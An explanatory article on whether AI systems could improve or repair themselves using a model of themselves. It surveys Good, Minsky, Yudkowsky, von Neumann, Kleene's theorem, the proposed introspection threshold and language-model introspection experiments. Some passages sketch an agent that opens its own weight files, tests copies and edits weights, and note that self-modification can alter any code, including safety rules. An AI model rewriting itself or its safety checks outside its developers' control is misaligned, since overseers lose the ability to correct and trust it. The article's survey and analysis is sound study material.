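# Self-improving and self-repairing AI: can a system extend its abilities from a model of itself?

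## What is the argument that an AI could build up its abilities from a model of itself?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps produce better versions of itself. For decades, people speculated about such machines without knowing how to build them. AI programs now routinely improve themselves in limited ways, by revising their own answers, training on data they generated, and editing parts of the code they run on. A closely related idea is self-repair, in which a system restores its own performance after damage or error, without outside help.

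A self-model is a system's internal representation of how it works, which it can use to predict its own behaviour. One argument is that an AI with an accurate self-model could find its own weak points, set many copies of itself to work on them, rewrite itself, and begin again from a stronger position. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky outlined the core of this argument in a passage that Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints. "Given a model of its own workings", Minsky wrote, a program could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself.

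### The parts of an AI system

Most of the current discussion concerns language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Developers set the weights by training the network, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

An agent is a language model plus the ordinary program code that lets it act. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, the code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In a coding agent, for example, the ability to write code is in the weights, while the scaffold opens files, runs tests and stores notes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop,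 reading the result of its last action and choosing the next until a stopping rule applies, but not when it answers a single question.

A running agent also builds up a temporary state, such as the conversation so far and any unfinished plans. Ren and colleagues keep this state separate from θ and Σ because the system usually discards it when the task ends. This separation lets us define a copy as another running instance of the same model, with the same weights but its own inputs and working memory. A successor is the changed or newly built system that results when a system modifies itself. The evaluator is whatever is used to judge whether the successor is better, and it may be a mathematical proof, a set of tests, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" is undefined without one.

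### What a self-model is

A pilot who knows that they need about a second to react, and longer when tired, has a self-model. The model is rough and includes nothing about neurons, but the pilot can use it to predict what they will do and act on the prediction by starting a manoeuvre earlier or handing over the controls. The pilot might have formed the model by noticing their own sluggishness. This is introspection, which means forming true beliefs about one's own states from the inside. Or they might have learned their reaction times from a simulator's log, which an instructor could have read just as well.

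Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, imagines an AI named Aisa that can detect when it applies a rule of thumb and what tends to follow. From these observations, Aisa learns to predict its own operation. It might then find that giving more computing power to a certain subprocess produces useful thoughts in certain situations, and start doing so on purpose. Aisa would then be using its self-model to guide its thinking as well as to predict it.

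Modelling a thing named Aisa is still different from modelling oneself. Yudkowsky recalls Douglas Lenat, who created the large knowledge base Cyc, saying that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc but did not know that it was Cyc. In Yudkowsky's account, the difference shows up in planning, because Aisa can only forecast another AI's actions but decides its own. A plan with three necessary actions makes sense only if Aisa expects its later self to carry out the second and third.

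### The five steps

No single author lays out the whole argument. Put together from several of them, it runs as follows.

1. A system can hold an accurate model of itself. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, defend the step with mathematics: a theorem of computability theory guarantees that there are programs able to recover their own source code and simulate it for a limited number of steps.

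2. The self-model lets the system find what limits it. For Zhang and colleagues this means comparing the self-model's predictions with what the system actually did and looking into the mismatches. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could inspect processes that are closed to human introspection, such as the forming of memories or the allocation of attention.

3. Copies of the system let it apply more thought than one run can. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists instant duplication among the advantages an AI would have over human programmers, along with the ease with which copies could work towards a common goal. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, argues that anyone who can build a machine of human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the whole scientific community. Yudkowsky suggests that a single AI might run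 several lines of thought at once to simulate different points of view.

4. The system can change itself and tell good changes from bad. Minsky made "some ability to recognize an improvement" a condition of any substantial progress. The strictest design of this kind is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will pay off.

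5. The improved system has a better self-model, so the cycle repeats. Minsky again is the source: Yampolskiy quotes a forecast of Minsky's about what will happen as the machine "improves both itself and its model of itself". The philosopher David Chalmers defends the repetition without the self-model. As Yampolskiy reports it, Chalmers reasons by induction that if each AI can produce a slightly more capable one, enough generations lead to superintelligence. The induction assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next AI.

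An imaginary agent that fixes software faults can show how the steps fit together. It finds from its records that it fails mostly on jobs that touch more than ten files, and it traces the failures to a memory tool that drops its earliest notes. It starts twenty copies of itself, and each designs a different memory tool. The evaluator is a set of old repair jobs with known answers, and the design that passes the most jobs goes into the scaffold. The successor fails less often. If the new tool also keeps fuller notes on how the agent works, the successor starts the next round with a more accurate model of its own failures.

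Improvement is possible without a self-model. Natural selection makes random changes and keeps what survives, and Yudkowsky describes it as the limiting case of design-and-test in which intelligence equals zero. A self-model is supposed to let a system direct its changes. The software agent above, for example, targeted the memory tool rather than altering its code at random.

Writers differ on what kind of self-model a system needs. Minsky thought that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving before it could improve itself substantially. Zhang and colleagues use a formal model to conjecture a stricter requirement, that a system can sustain repeated self-modification only if it starts with a description of itself that it can recover, simulate and edit. They suggest that AI systems that fall short of this accumulate errors and stall. They do not claim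 that meeting the requirement guarantees progress, which also depends on the evaluator and on how the system generates its changes.

### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described the self-improvement loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument requires a machine skilled at designing machines, but not one with a model of itself. Good thought its builders would need to understand the human brain. The self-model appears in Minsky's passage a year later.

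Yudkowsky then made self-understanding part of a design. A seed AI, in the 2002 definition, is "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The last of these terms means self-improvement that also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky expected self-understanding to come in stages:

- At the lowest stage the AI handles its code as an optimising compiler does. A compiler of this sort makes programs run faster with no grasp of what they are for.
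- One stage up, the AI has simple beliefs about the purpose of a piece of code, and could see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common.
- Later it can connect simple measures of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to hand, with particular algorithms, which lets it invent and test new ones.
- At the highest stage it can trace a continuous line from an abstract idea of intelligence, through observation of its own thinking, down to its source code.

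A young seed AI would therefore understand only small parts of itself, and would improve them against simple measures that its programmers supplied. Yudkowsky wrote explicitly that the programmers would dominate this early period. In his account, recursive self-improvement would result from having built a fairly intelligent system, and nobody should hope to start it from an unintelligent core.

Many AI researchers thought the whole idea was mistaken. Hall reports that they dismissed the notion of a machine improving itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Their view rested on half a century of disappointing results. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, while more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for new mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb,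 came closest to the learning researchers wanted, but their progress stalled.

Hall also distinguishes the ability to build an equal from the ability to build something better. If humans can build an AI that is their equal, that AI could presumably build another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that either of them could build a better one. The argument therefore depends on whether there is some level of learning ability from which a program can keep improving itself without limit. Hall concludes that there is, mainly because there is no apparent upper bound on what science as a whole can learn.

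### Three levels of self-improvement

Programs that change themselves are common, and most of them have nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy sorts them into three levels.

A system can modify itself without improving its abilities. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to escape detection, which changes how the code looks but not what it does.

Weak self-improvement raises a system's performance without changing its underlying method. One example is a genetic algorithm, which finds better settings for a program by trial and selection. The gains shrink quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on itself. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, with no further gain after a few more passes.

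Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires each version of a system to be better than the original at producing later versions. The process could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one several times. Adding more of the same hardware, such as memory, does not qualify because it does not make the system better at improving itself, but engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify.

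Yudkowsky had made nearly the same distinction by dividing any process of self-improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace, but the brains producing it have hardly changed, so it counts as weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver better at improving.

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the strong level. Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached it. Der Spiegel (2026) cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying the same and warning that such systems might come before most institutions are ready. The November 2026 survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* covers agents that act in virtual or physical environments. It counts an update as recursive only if it also changes the components that produce and accept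 changes, such as the training pipeline and the evaluators, and it finds few systems that do this.

### What "self" refers to

If a system replaces most of its code several times, it is unclear what has improved "itself". Yampolskiy raises this problem and proposes to avoid it by speaking of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. The same problem arises with language models, because "self" might mean at least four things, and the five steps require something different for each.

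If the self is the weights, the self-model has to describe a vast array of unlabeled learned numbers, and the system changes itself by changing those numbers, normally through training. Zhang and colleagues allow that the description could be compressed. They also point out that a current model's weights are orders of magnitude larger than the text it can take in at once, and that there is no established evidence that deployed models read and control their own weights.

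If the self includes both the weights and the scaffold, part of the task becomes much easier, because a scaffold is readable text that an agent can open and edit like any other program. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. However, an agent that edits its scaffold but not the model inside it has changed only part of itself. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to the Gödel Agent, a system that rewrites its own control code.

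The self can also be defined much more narrowly, as one running copy. What that copy learns during a task is lost with its temporary state unless something writes the lesson into the scaffold or the weights, and Ren and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for such lasting changes. This definition also changes the step about copies, since the other copies are now separate systems working alongside it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes a growing literature on where to draw these boundaries, some of which also counts the persona, the character a model presents across many conversations, as a possible self. It cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that how an AI's identity is framed can influence its behaviour and what it reports about itself. The choice of "self" can therefore affect the behaviour that a self-model has to predict.

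Finally, the self may be a laboratory's whole development process, with its researchers, AI agents, automated tests and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good's idea this way, as feedback in technological development that need not involve any single program rewriting its own code. Much of the recent news fits this meaning. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in that phrase means, and discusses an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models had made as much benchmark progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

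Yampolskiy would class a mixed team of people and programs as indirect improvement, and was reluctant to call it self-improvement at all while the human scientists remain unenhanced. A laboratory also doesn't need a self-model in the sense of the first step. Knowledge of how its systems work is spread across engineers, experiment logs and the models, and no one part has to represent the whole. A laboratory can therefore speed up its research with AI even if none of its models accurately represents its own workings.

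## Can a system contain a working model of itself?

The first step of the argument requires a system to hold an accurate model of itself, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. A complete description of a system must cover every part of it, including the description itself if the system stores it internally. The description must then contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on. In the same way, a perfectly detailed map lying on the ground in the country it shows would have to include a smaller map of itself, which would have to include a still smaller one, without end.

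A finite text cannot contain a complete word-for-word copy of itself plus anything else, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole text. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. But a system can still have access to its full description if it stores a description of its working parts and rebuilds the rest when needed.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Here is one in the programming language Python:

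```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half of the program stores a piece of text under the name c. The second half treats that text as a template and inserts the same text into it. Python replaces the marker %r with the inserted text, in quotation marks, and replaces %% with a single percent sign. The output is "c = ", then the stored text in quotation marks, then "; print(c % c)", which matches the whole program character for character.

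The stored text has the two characters %r where a copy of itself would go. The program uses the text twice, once as a template and once as the quoted text that fills it in. The regress stops there because quoting a text does not require a further description of it.

Programmers consider it cheating for a quine to open its own source file and print the contents, because the program would then be getting its description from outside itself.

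### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the same solution for physical machines in the 1940s. His lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published after his death, start from a puzzle. Living things produce others like themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become more elaborate. But a machine that builds another machine needs a full description of the product, plus rules for assembling it, so it seems that the builder must always be more complicated than anything it builds.

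Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, such as girders, muscles and switches. The machine has three units:

- The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, operates A and B in the right order.

The tape describes the constructor, copier and controller together. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, goes through one cycle of reproduction. The controller feeds the tape to the copier, which makes three copies and destroys the original. The constructor uses up one copy building a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine receives the second copy so that it can reproduce too, and the parent keeps the third for its next cycle.

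According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, using the tape twice avoids the regress. The tape describes the machine but not itself, so the machine follows the tape to build a new machine and then copies the tape for the new machine to use. A quine's quoted text is copied in the same way.

Von Neumann also considered a machine that would examine an object, list its parts and build a duplicate, and thought this would be harder. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is difficult even to keep track of which ones are already on the list, whereas a tape is a single line that can be read in order. This suggests that an AI with access to its own design has an advantage over one that has to work out the design by inspecting itself.

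The machine can also produce offspring more capable than itself. If it has a fourth unit, D, that does some other job, and the tape also describes D, then a change to the description of D passes to all later generations. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a critical level of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, while those below it can only build simpler ones. The lectures put the minimum in the millions of parts, but this was a guess, and von Neumann acknowledged that he had no precise definition of complexity.

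### Kleene's recursion theorem

The quine and the self-reproducing machine are both instances of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Treat every program as a piece of text, and write run(e) for the behaviour of program e, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Let f be any mechanical procedure that takes in the text of a program and always finishes by returning the text of another. Then there is a program e such that

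run(e) = run(f(e))

In words, whatever f does to programs, some program behaves the same as its transformed version, though their texts may differ. To get a quine, let f turn any text x into a program that prints x. The theorem then gives a program e that behaves like f(e), so e prints its own text.

The proof constructs e. Let h be a procedure that turns any program u into a new program, h(u), which runs u on u's own text, treats the result as a program, and runs that program on the input h(u) was given. Producing h(u) only requires editing text, so it always finishes. Now let v be a program that takes any text x and returns f(h(x)), and let e be h(v). Running e means running v on its own text and then running the result. Given its own text, v returns f(h(v)), which is f(e), so running e amounts to running f(e).

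In programming terms, this means any program can include the instruction "get my own source code". The theorem guarantees that a version of the program exists that can carry out this instruction without opening a file or receiving the code as input.

### From self-simulation to self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to build a self-improving program. They start with a procedure, f_T, that simulates any program for at most T steps. Applying the theorem to f_T gives a program that simulates its own code for up to T steps. They take this construction from a textbook by Nigel Cutland, who named the program "introspection".

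The program needs the limit T because it would otherwise simulate itself simulating itself, and never get a result. But the limit also leaves the simulation incomplete. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps, and the program has to rebuild its source code first, so the simulated run stops before finishing its own simulation. The program can still learn how it handles other work, such as a test problem it solves within the limit.

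Zhang and colleagues then add two components. An evaluator, V, examines the record of the simulation and returns a verdict, such as a score. A modifier, M, takes the verdict and the original code and returns changed code. Together they turn a program x into a successor x′:

x′ = M(V(f_T(x)))

If f is the procedure that turns x into x′, Kleene's theorem provides a program that behaves the same before and after the modification, which is no improvement. The construction instead needs f to turn x into a program that computes and outputs x′. The paper's main text applies the theorem in the first way, but its appendix defines the self-improving program in the second way. Each program outputs its successor, which runs next.

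For example, suppose a program sorts lists by splitting them into blocks of 50 items. It reconstructs its own source code and simulates itself sorting test lists for a million steps. An evaluator, V, counts the lists sorted, and a modifier, M, raises or lowers the block size based on that count. The program then outputs its source code with the new block size, and the successor repeats the process. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but not that M's changes help. By Rice's theorem, no evaluator can recognise improvements in every case.

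A programmer has to set up the self-reference only once. As long as a change leaves the program's core intact, the successor gets an updated description of itself and can continue making changes. The program can even replace the core, the part that makes the changes. It stores the new core as inactive data, then switches its starting point to the new core, which overwrites the old one.

### The introspection threshold

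Zhang and colleagues see this program as the counterpart of von Neumann's critical size. They define the "introspection threshold" as the point at which a system can recover, simulate and edit its own description, and conjecture that sustained self-modification requires crossing it. They also give a stronger, informal version of the conjecture, in which systems at or above the threshold keep improving. Two theorems support the weaker version.

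Their completeness theorem shows that any program of this kind can turn into any source code through a finite chain of self-modifications, and that every program in the chain before the last one can still introspect. Self-modification can therefore change any part of the code, including any safety rules. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order of length until it reaches the target. There are about 10^301 possible texts of just 1,000 bits, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a program would find a useful change in practice.

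Conversely, the necessity theorem shows that a system that can make any change to itself must be able to produce a complete description of itself. The theorem assumes that the system is finite, that nobody supplies it with its own code from outside, and that it computes each change itself, which excludes random damage and edits by other people. The system must also be able to write any content at any place in its code while leaving the rest as it was, and its successor must keep this ability. The proof considers the edit that changes nothing. To carry it out, the system has to output its entire code, which is a complete description of itself. A literal copy won't fit inside the system, so it needs a stored description and a part that expands the description, like a quine.

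This proof depends mainly on the requirement that the system can change any part of itself. An agent that rewrites only its memory tool needs little more than a description of that tool. Ordinary computers also let a program overwrite one byte of its stored code without reading the rest, so a system can change itself without writing itself out in full. Under the paper's definitions, such a program is not self-contained, because the computer gives it access to its code. The theorem therefore does not cover many of the ways a practical system might improve itself.

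Neither theorem is about language models, as Zhang and colleagues say explicitly. They describe the claim that current models fall below the threshold as a judgement about how the models are built, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. Their main evidence is that self-improvement tends to stall. Systems that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and models that correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often get worse.

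The lack of a good self-model could explain this pattern, but so could poor feedback. Schaul (2024) argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that an agent can master any skill without new information from outside if it has feedback that matches the real goal, broad enough experience and enough computing capacity. A self-model is not among these conditions. Zhang and colleagues accept that one known cause of decline, repeated training on text that earlier models wrote, would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of a system's self-model while keeping its feedback the same.

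### Limits on self-prediction

Kleene's theorem also shows that perfect self-prediction is impossible in general. Suppose a procedure P always finished and correctly predicted whether any given program would answer yes or no. By the theorem, we could write a program that gets its own source code, runs P on it, and gives the opposite of the predicted answer. P would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure exists.

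This argument applies only to a system that reads the prediction before acting and then does something different. A prediction can be right if the system doesn't see it before acting. A program that always answers yes is also easy to predict, even for the program itself.

A related limit concerns time. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd considers "deciders", which include anything from a thermostat upwards that takes in information and issues a decision. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes his central result: any general method for working out whether a decider will reach a decision within time T, and what it will decide, must take longer than T for some decisions. Lloyd concludes that deciders cannot in general know their decisions before going through the process of making them.

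Lloyd also writes that simulating a decision is strictly harder than making it. This is true of general methods but not of every case. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" takes a while to run, but anyone who reads its code can predict the output at once.

A self-model must use shortcuts of this kind to be useful for planning. A system can use an exact simulation of itself to test a modification before adopting it, but on the same hardware the simulation generally gives no answer sooner than running the system would, and it takes up memory for a second copy. To look ahead, a system needs a model that omits most of the detail, as the pilot's rough knowledge of their own reaction time does. Such a model will sometimes be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that uses one to improve itself may neglect whatever the model omits.

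### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that learns an approximate self-model from experience. The design addresses a problem with agents that rate each action by calculating its consequences many steps ahead. Suppose such an agent could add memory to its own computer. To rate that action properly, it would have to calculate what it would do with the extra memory, and it doesn't have enough memory to do this. It might manage a slow version of the calculation, but its environment would change before it finished.

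Hibbard's agent looks back at its record instead. For each past action, it calculates how much value followed, giving less weight to later results. This produces a history of actions paired with values. The agent then searches for a model that fits the history well, with a preference for simpler models, and uses it to predict the value of each action it could take next. If P(r | a) is the model's probability that action a will lead to value r, the agent's rating for the action is

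v(a) = Σ r × P(r | a)

where the sum covers all possible values of r. The agent takes the action with the highest rating. Because the agent's computing power affected its past results, the model picks up that influence as well. If earlier upgrades led to better results, another upgrade gets a high rating.

Hibbard argues that an agent can model itself without circularity because, with a limited history and limited resources, it can only learn an approximate model. This model does not have to contain a full copy of the agent, which would in turn have to contain the model. As an example, Hibbard cites work by Ferreira that found an approximate relationship between a chess program's playing strength and how many moves ahead it searches. One can use this relationship to estimate how strong an improved version will be before building it, without working out any of its moves.

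A self-model of this type can also help an agent cope with being predictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with enough computing power to model a deterministic opponent can win every round. The losing agent's self-model would learn to give low ratings to both heads and tails. Hibbard therefore also lets the agent choose at random, using a source of randomness that other agents cannot see. An agent that picks heads and tails with equal probability wins half its games on average, however powerful its opponent.

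The approach is limited because the agent has to learn from changes it has already been through. Hibbard proposes a training stage that forces upgrades and damage on the agent so that it can learn their effects. This would help it judge another memory upgrade but not a completely new algorithm, and recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's strong sense could involve several new algorithms. Hibbard's equations are also a specification, not a practical program. Finding the best model exactly would take far more computing power than any machine we could build would provide, so a real agent would have to approximate that step too.

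### Do language models lack what they need?

Zhang and colleagues place language models below the threshold partly because nobody has shown that deployed models can access their own weights. They add that weights are numerical, so a model could represent them only approximately, and the errors would build up over repeated cycles of self-modification. This is a fair objection to a network that tries to represent its weights in its own internal activity, but it doesn't apply to weights stored in a file. Each weight in the file is a fixed number of bits, so a computer can copy it repeatedly without error.

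Another reason is limited depth. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and for each piece it passes information once through a fixed number of layers. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that places a single pass in a class of computations called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the computations a circuit can do without getting deeper as the input gets longer. A single pass therefore cannot repeat a step as many times as a self-simulation might require.

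Models can partly get around this by writing out their reasoning, because later passes can use the text that earlier passes produced. Zhang and colleagues reply that this loop operates on text, not on the weights, and that the model imitates its likely output instead of simulating the process that produces it.

Both reasons look weaker for an agent that can open its own weight files. Suppose an agent runs on a model with downloadable weights and has full use of the computer where they are stored. If the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the file takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the model could take in as text. But the agent can instead write a program that loads the file, runs a second instance on test inputs, and records the activity in each layer. It can then change some of the weights and run the tests again. The depth of a single pass is no longer a barrier either,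 because the computer runs the simulation and can make as many passes as the test requires.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model is not self-contained if an operator feeds it its own weights, so its self-modification still depends on outside support. Such a model is like the cheating quine that opens its own file.

However, the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system includes the weight file and the software that loads it, it closely resembles von Neumann's machine, because the computer copies the file without interpreting it and interprets it when running the model. Von Neumann's machine also relied on its surroundings for parts. Whether the agent counts as self-contained affects how independent it is, but not which experiments it can run or which weights it can change.

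The agent still has to interpret the file, since the weights carry no labels. It can run the second instance to see how that instance behaves, but each test takes about as much computing as the behaviour it reveals. To choose a good change, the agent has to condense many test results into an account of which weights or inputs lead to which failures. It also has to allow for the possibility that it will act differently from the tested instance once it has read a result, because the tested instance did not have that result in its working memory.

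An engineer with the same weights file could run the same tests and reach the same account, so access to its own weights does not by itself let the agent understand how it works better than an outsider can.

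## How well do today's AI models know themselves?

Language models can answer questions about themselves, but someone who has read about language models could answer those questions too. To show that a model has introspected, researchers look for privileged access, a system's advantage over an equally informed outsider in predicting or describing itself. People seem to have some privileged access. For example, someone trying to remember a name can often tell that they know it before it comes to mind, which an observer couldn't tell by watching them.

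Researchers have asked models to predict their own behaviour, report what is happening inside them, and judge which tasks they can do. A model can do fairly well at one of these and badly at the others.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if someone showed it the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. In a separate conversation, they gave the same model the list and asked for the next country. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and continue the list. The model also had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

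Without special training, models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example paired a hypothetical question with what the model had actually done. After 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This gain could have come from the examples alone, which another model could study just as well. So the experimenters trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and compared their predictions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the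 gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. For GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, the advantage in self-prediction was less than one percentage point.

The models had also learned about how often they give different answers, although the training examples showed only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model asked to name an animal picks "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a model that knows itself well should predict "a" with that probability. On questions like this one, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o, also trained on Llama's behaviour, had an error of 21.3.

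A self-improving system would also need its self-model to stay accurate as it changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Its self-model had partly updated, even though none of the 1,000 examples asked the model about itself.

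Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by simulating it. Its earlier layers would compute the answer it would give, and its later layers would extract the relevant property of that answer. For example, if the model were asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it would first compute "Fuji" and then extract "u".

This explanation fits the failures. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a response. A model produces a long response over many passes through its layers, and it cannot fit all of them into the single pass that precedes its prediction. Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself, although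 a model that predicts itself well should be able to predict what a copy will do. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

These results are awkward for the self-improvement argument because Binder's models can predict single words, which take almost no time to produce, but not long pieces of work, where prediction would save effort.

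The advantage also looks less impressive if the outsider can run the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a strict standard that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. A system's knowledge of itself counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. GPT-4o could study Llama's past answers but could not run Llama. An outsider who can run Llama can ask it for the next country and read off the second letter. This takes about as much computing as asking Llama for a prediction and is right far more often.

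Song and colleagues also looked at what models know about language, such as which sentences are grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that Song and colleagues found some smaller models fail to introspect about this knowledge. The finding is compatible with the results of Binder and colleagues, who also saw very little self-prediction before training and almost no advantage in their weakest model. But it suggests that a model may have privileged access about one subject but not another.

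Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky decisions could say they were inclined to take risks. Singh and colleagues summarise an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice, and then reported those weights accurately. This is closer to the kind of self-knowledge that would help a system adjust its decisions. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored these facts about themselves during training, and may not be observing the decision as they make it.

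### Reporting its own internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, these change with every input. A model's report on its internal state is a claim about its activations. Such a report is hard to check through conversation alone, because models learn from human writing full of people describing their thoughts, and so can produce a convincing description of an inner state whether or not they have it.

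Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known state into the model and checking whether its reports changed. The method, concept injection, has two stages. The experimenter first records the activations that a concept produces, such as those for a text in capital letters, and subtracts the activations for a comparable text without it. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that stands for the concept. The experimenter then adds v to the activations at one layer while the model works on something else:

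h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's normal activation, h′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they may have injected a "thought" and ask whether it detects one.

When Lindsey injected the pattern for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. The standard versions of the models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

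A "yes" from these models is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials include an injection. A "yes" then makes an injection almost certain, while a "no" only lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%, because the model misses four out of five injections.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models consult their internal states without being told to. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently checked the word against those activations. A self-improving system could use an ability like this to tell its own mistakes from interference by someone else.

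Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on context. Even in successful trials, the model may invent much of its description. The experiment can confirm that the model detected something and named the right concept, but not that the concept felt "overly intense", a phrase from one response.

### What the detections amount to

Several groups repeated the injection experiment in 2026 on models with downloadable weights. They reproduced the basic effect, but the models often named the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into large models from the Qwen and Llama families. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported an injection when there was none. But they named the right concept in at most 14% of cases, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were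 "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If so, a self-improving system could use this signal to know when to look for a problem, but it would have to find the problem by other means.

Some of the detections may only reflect a general tendency to say yes to strange questions, which injection seems to increase. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions to which the answer was plainly no. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen said in 29% of responses that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates at the best layers were still higher than this, so a general bias can explain only some of the effect there.

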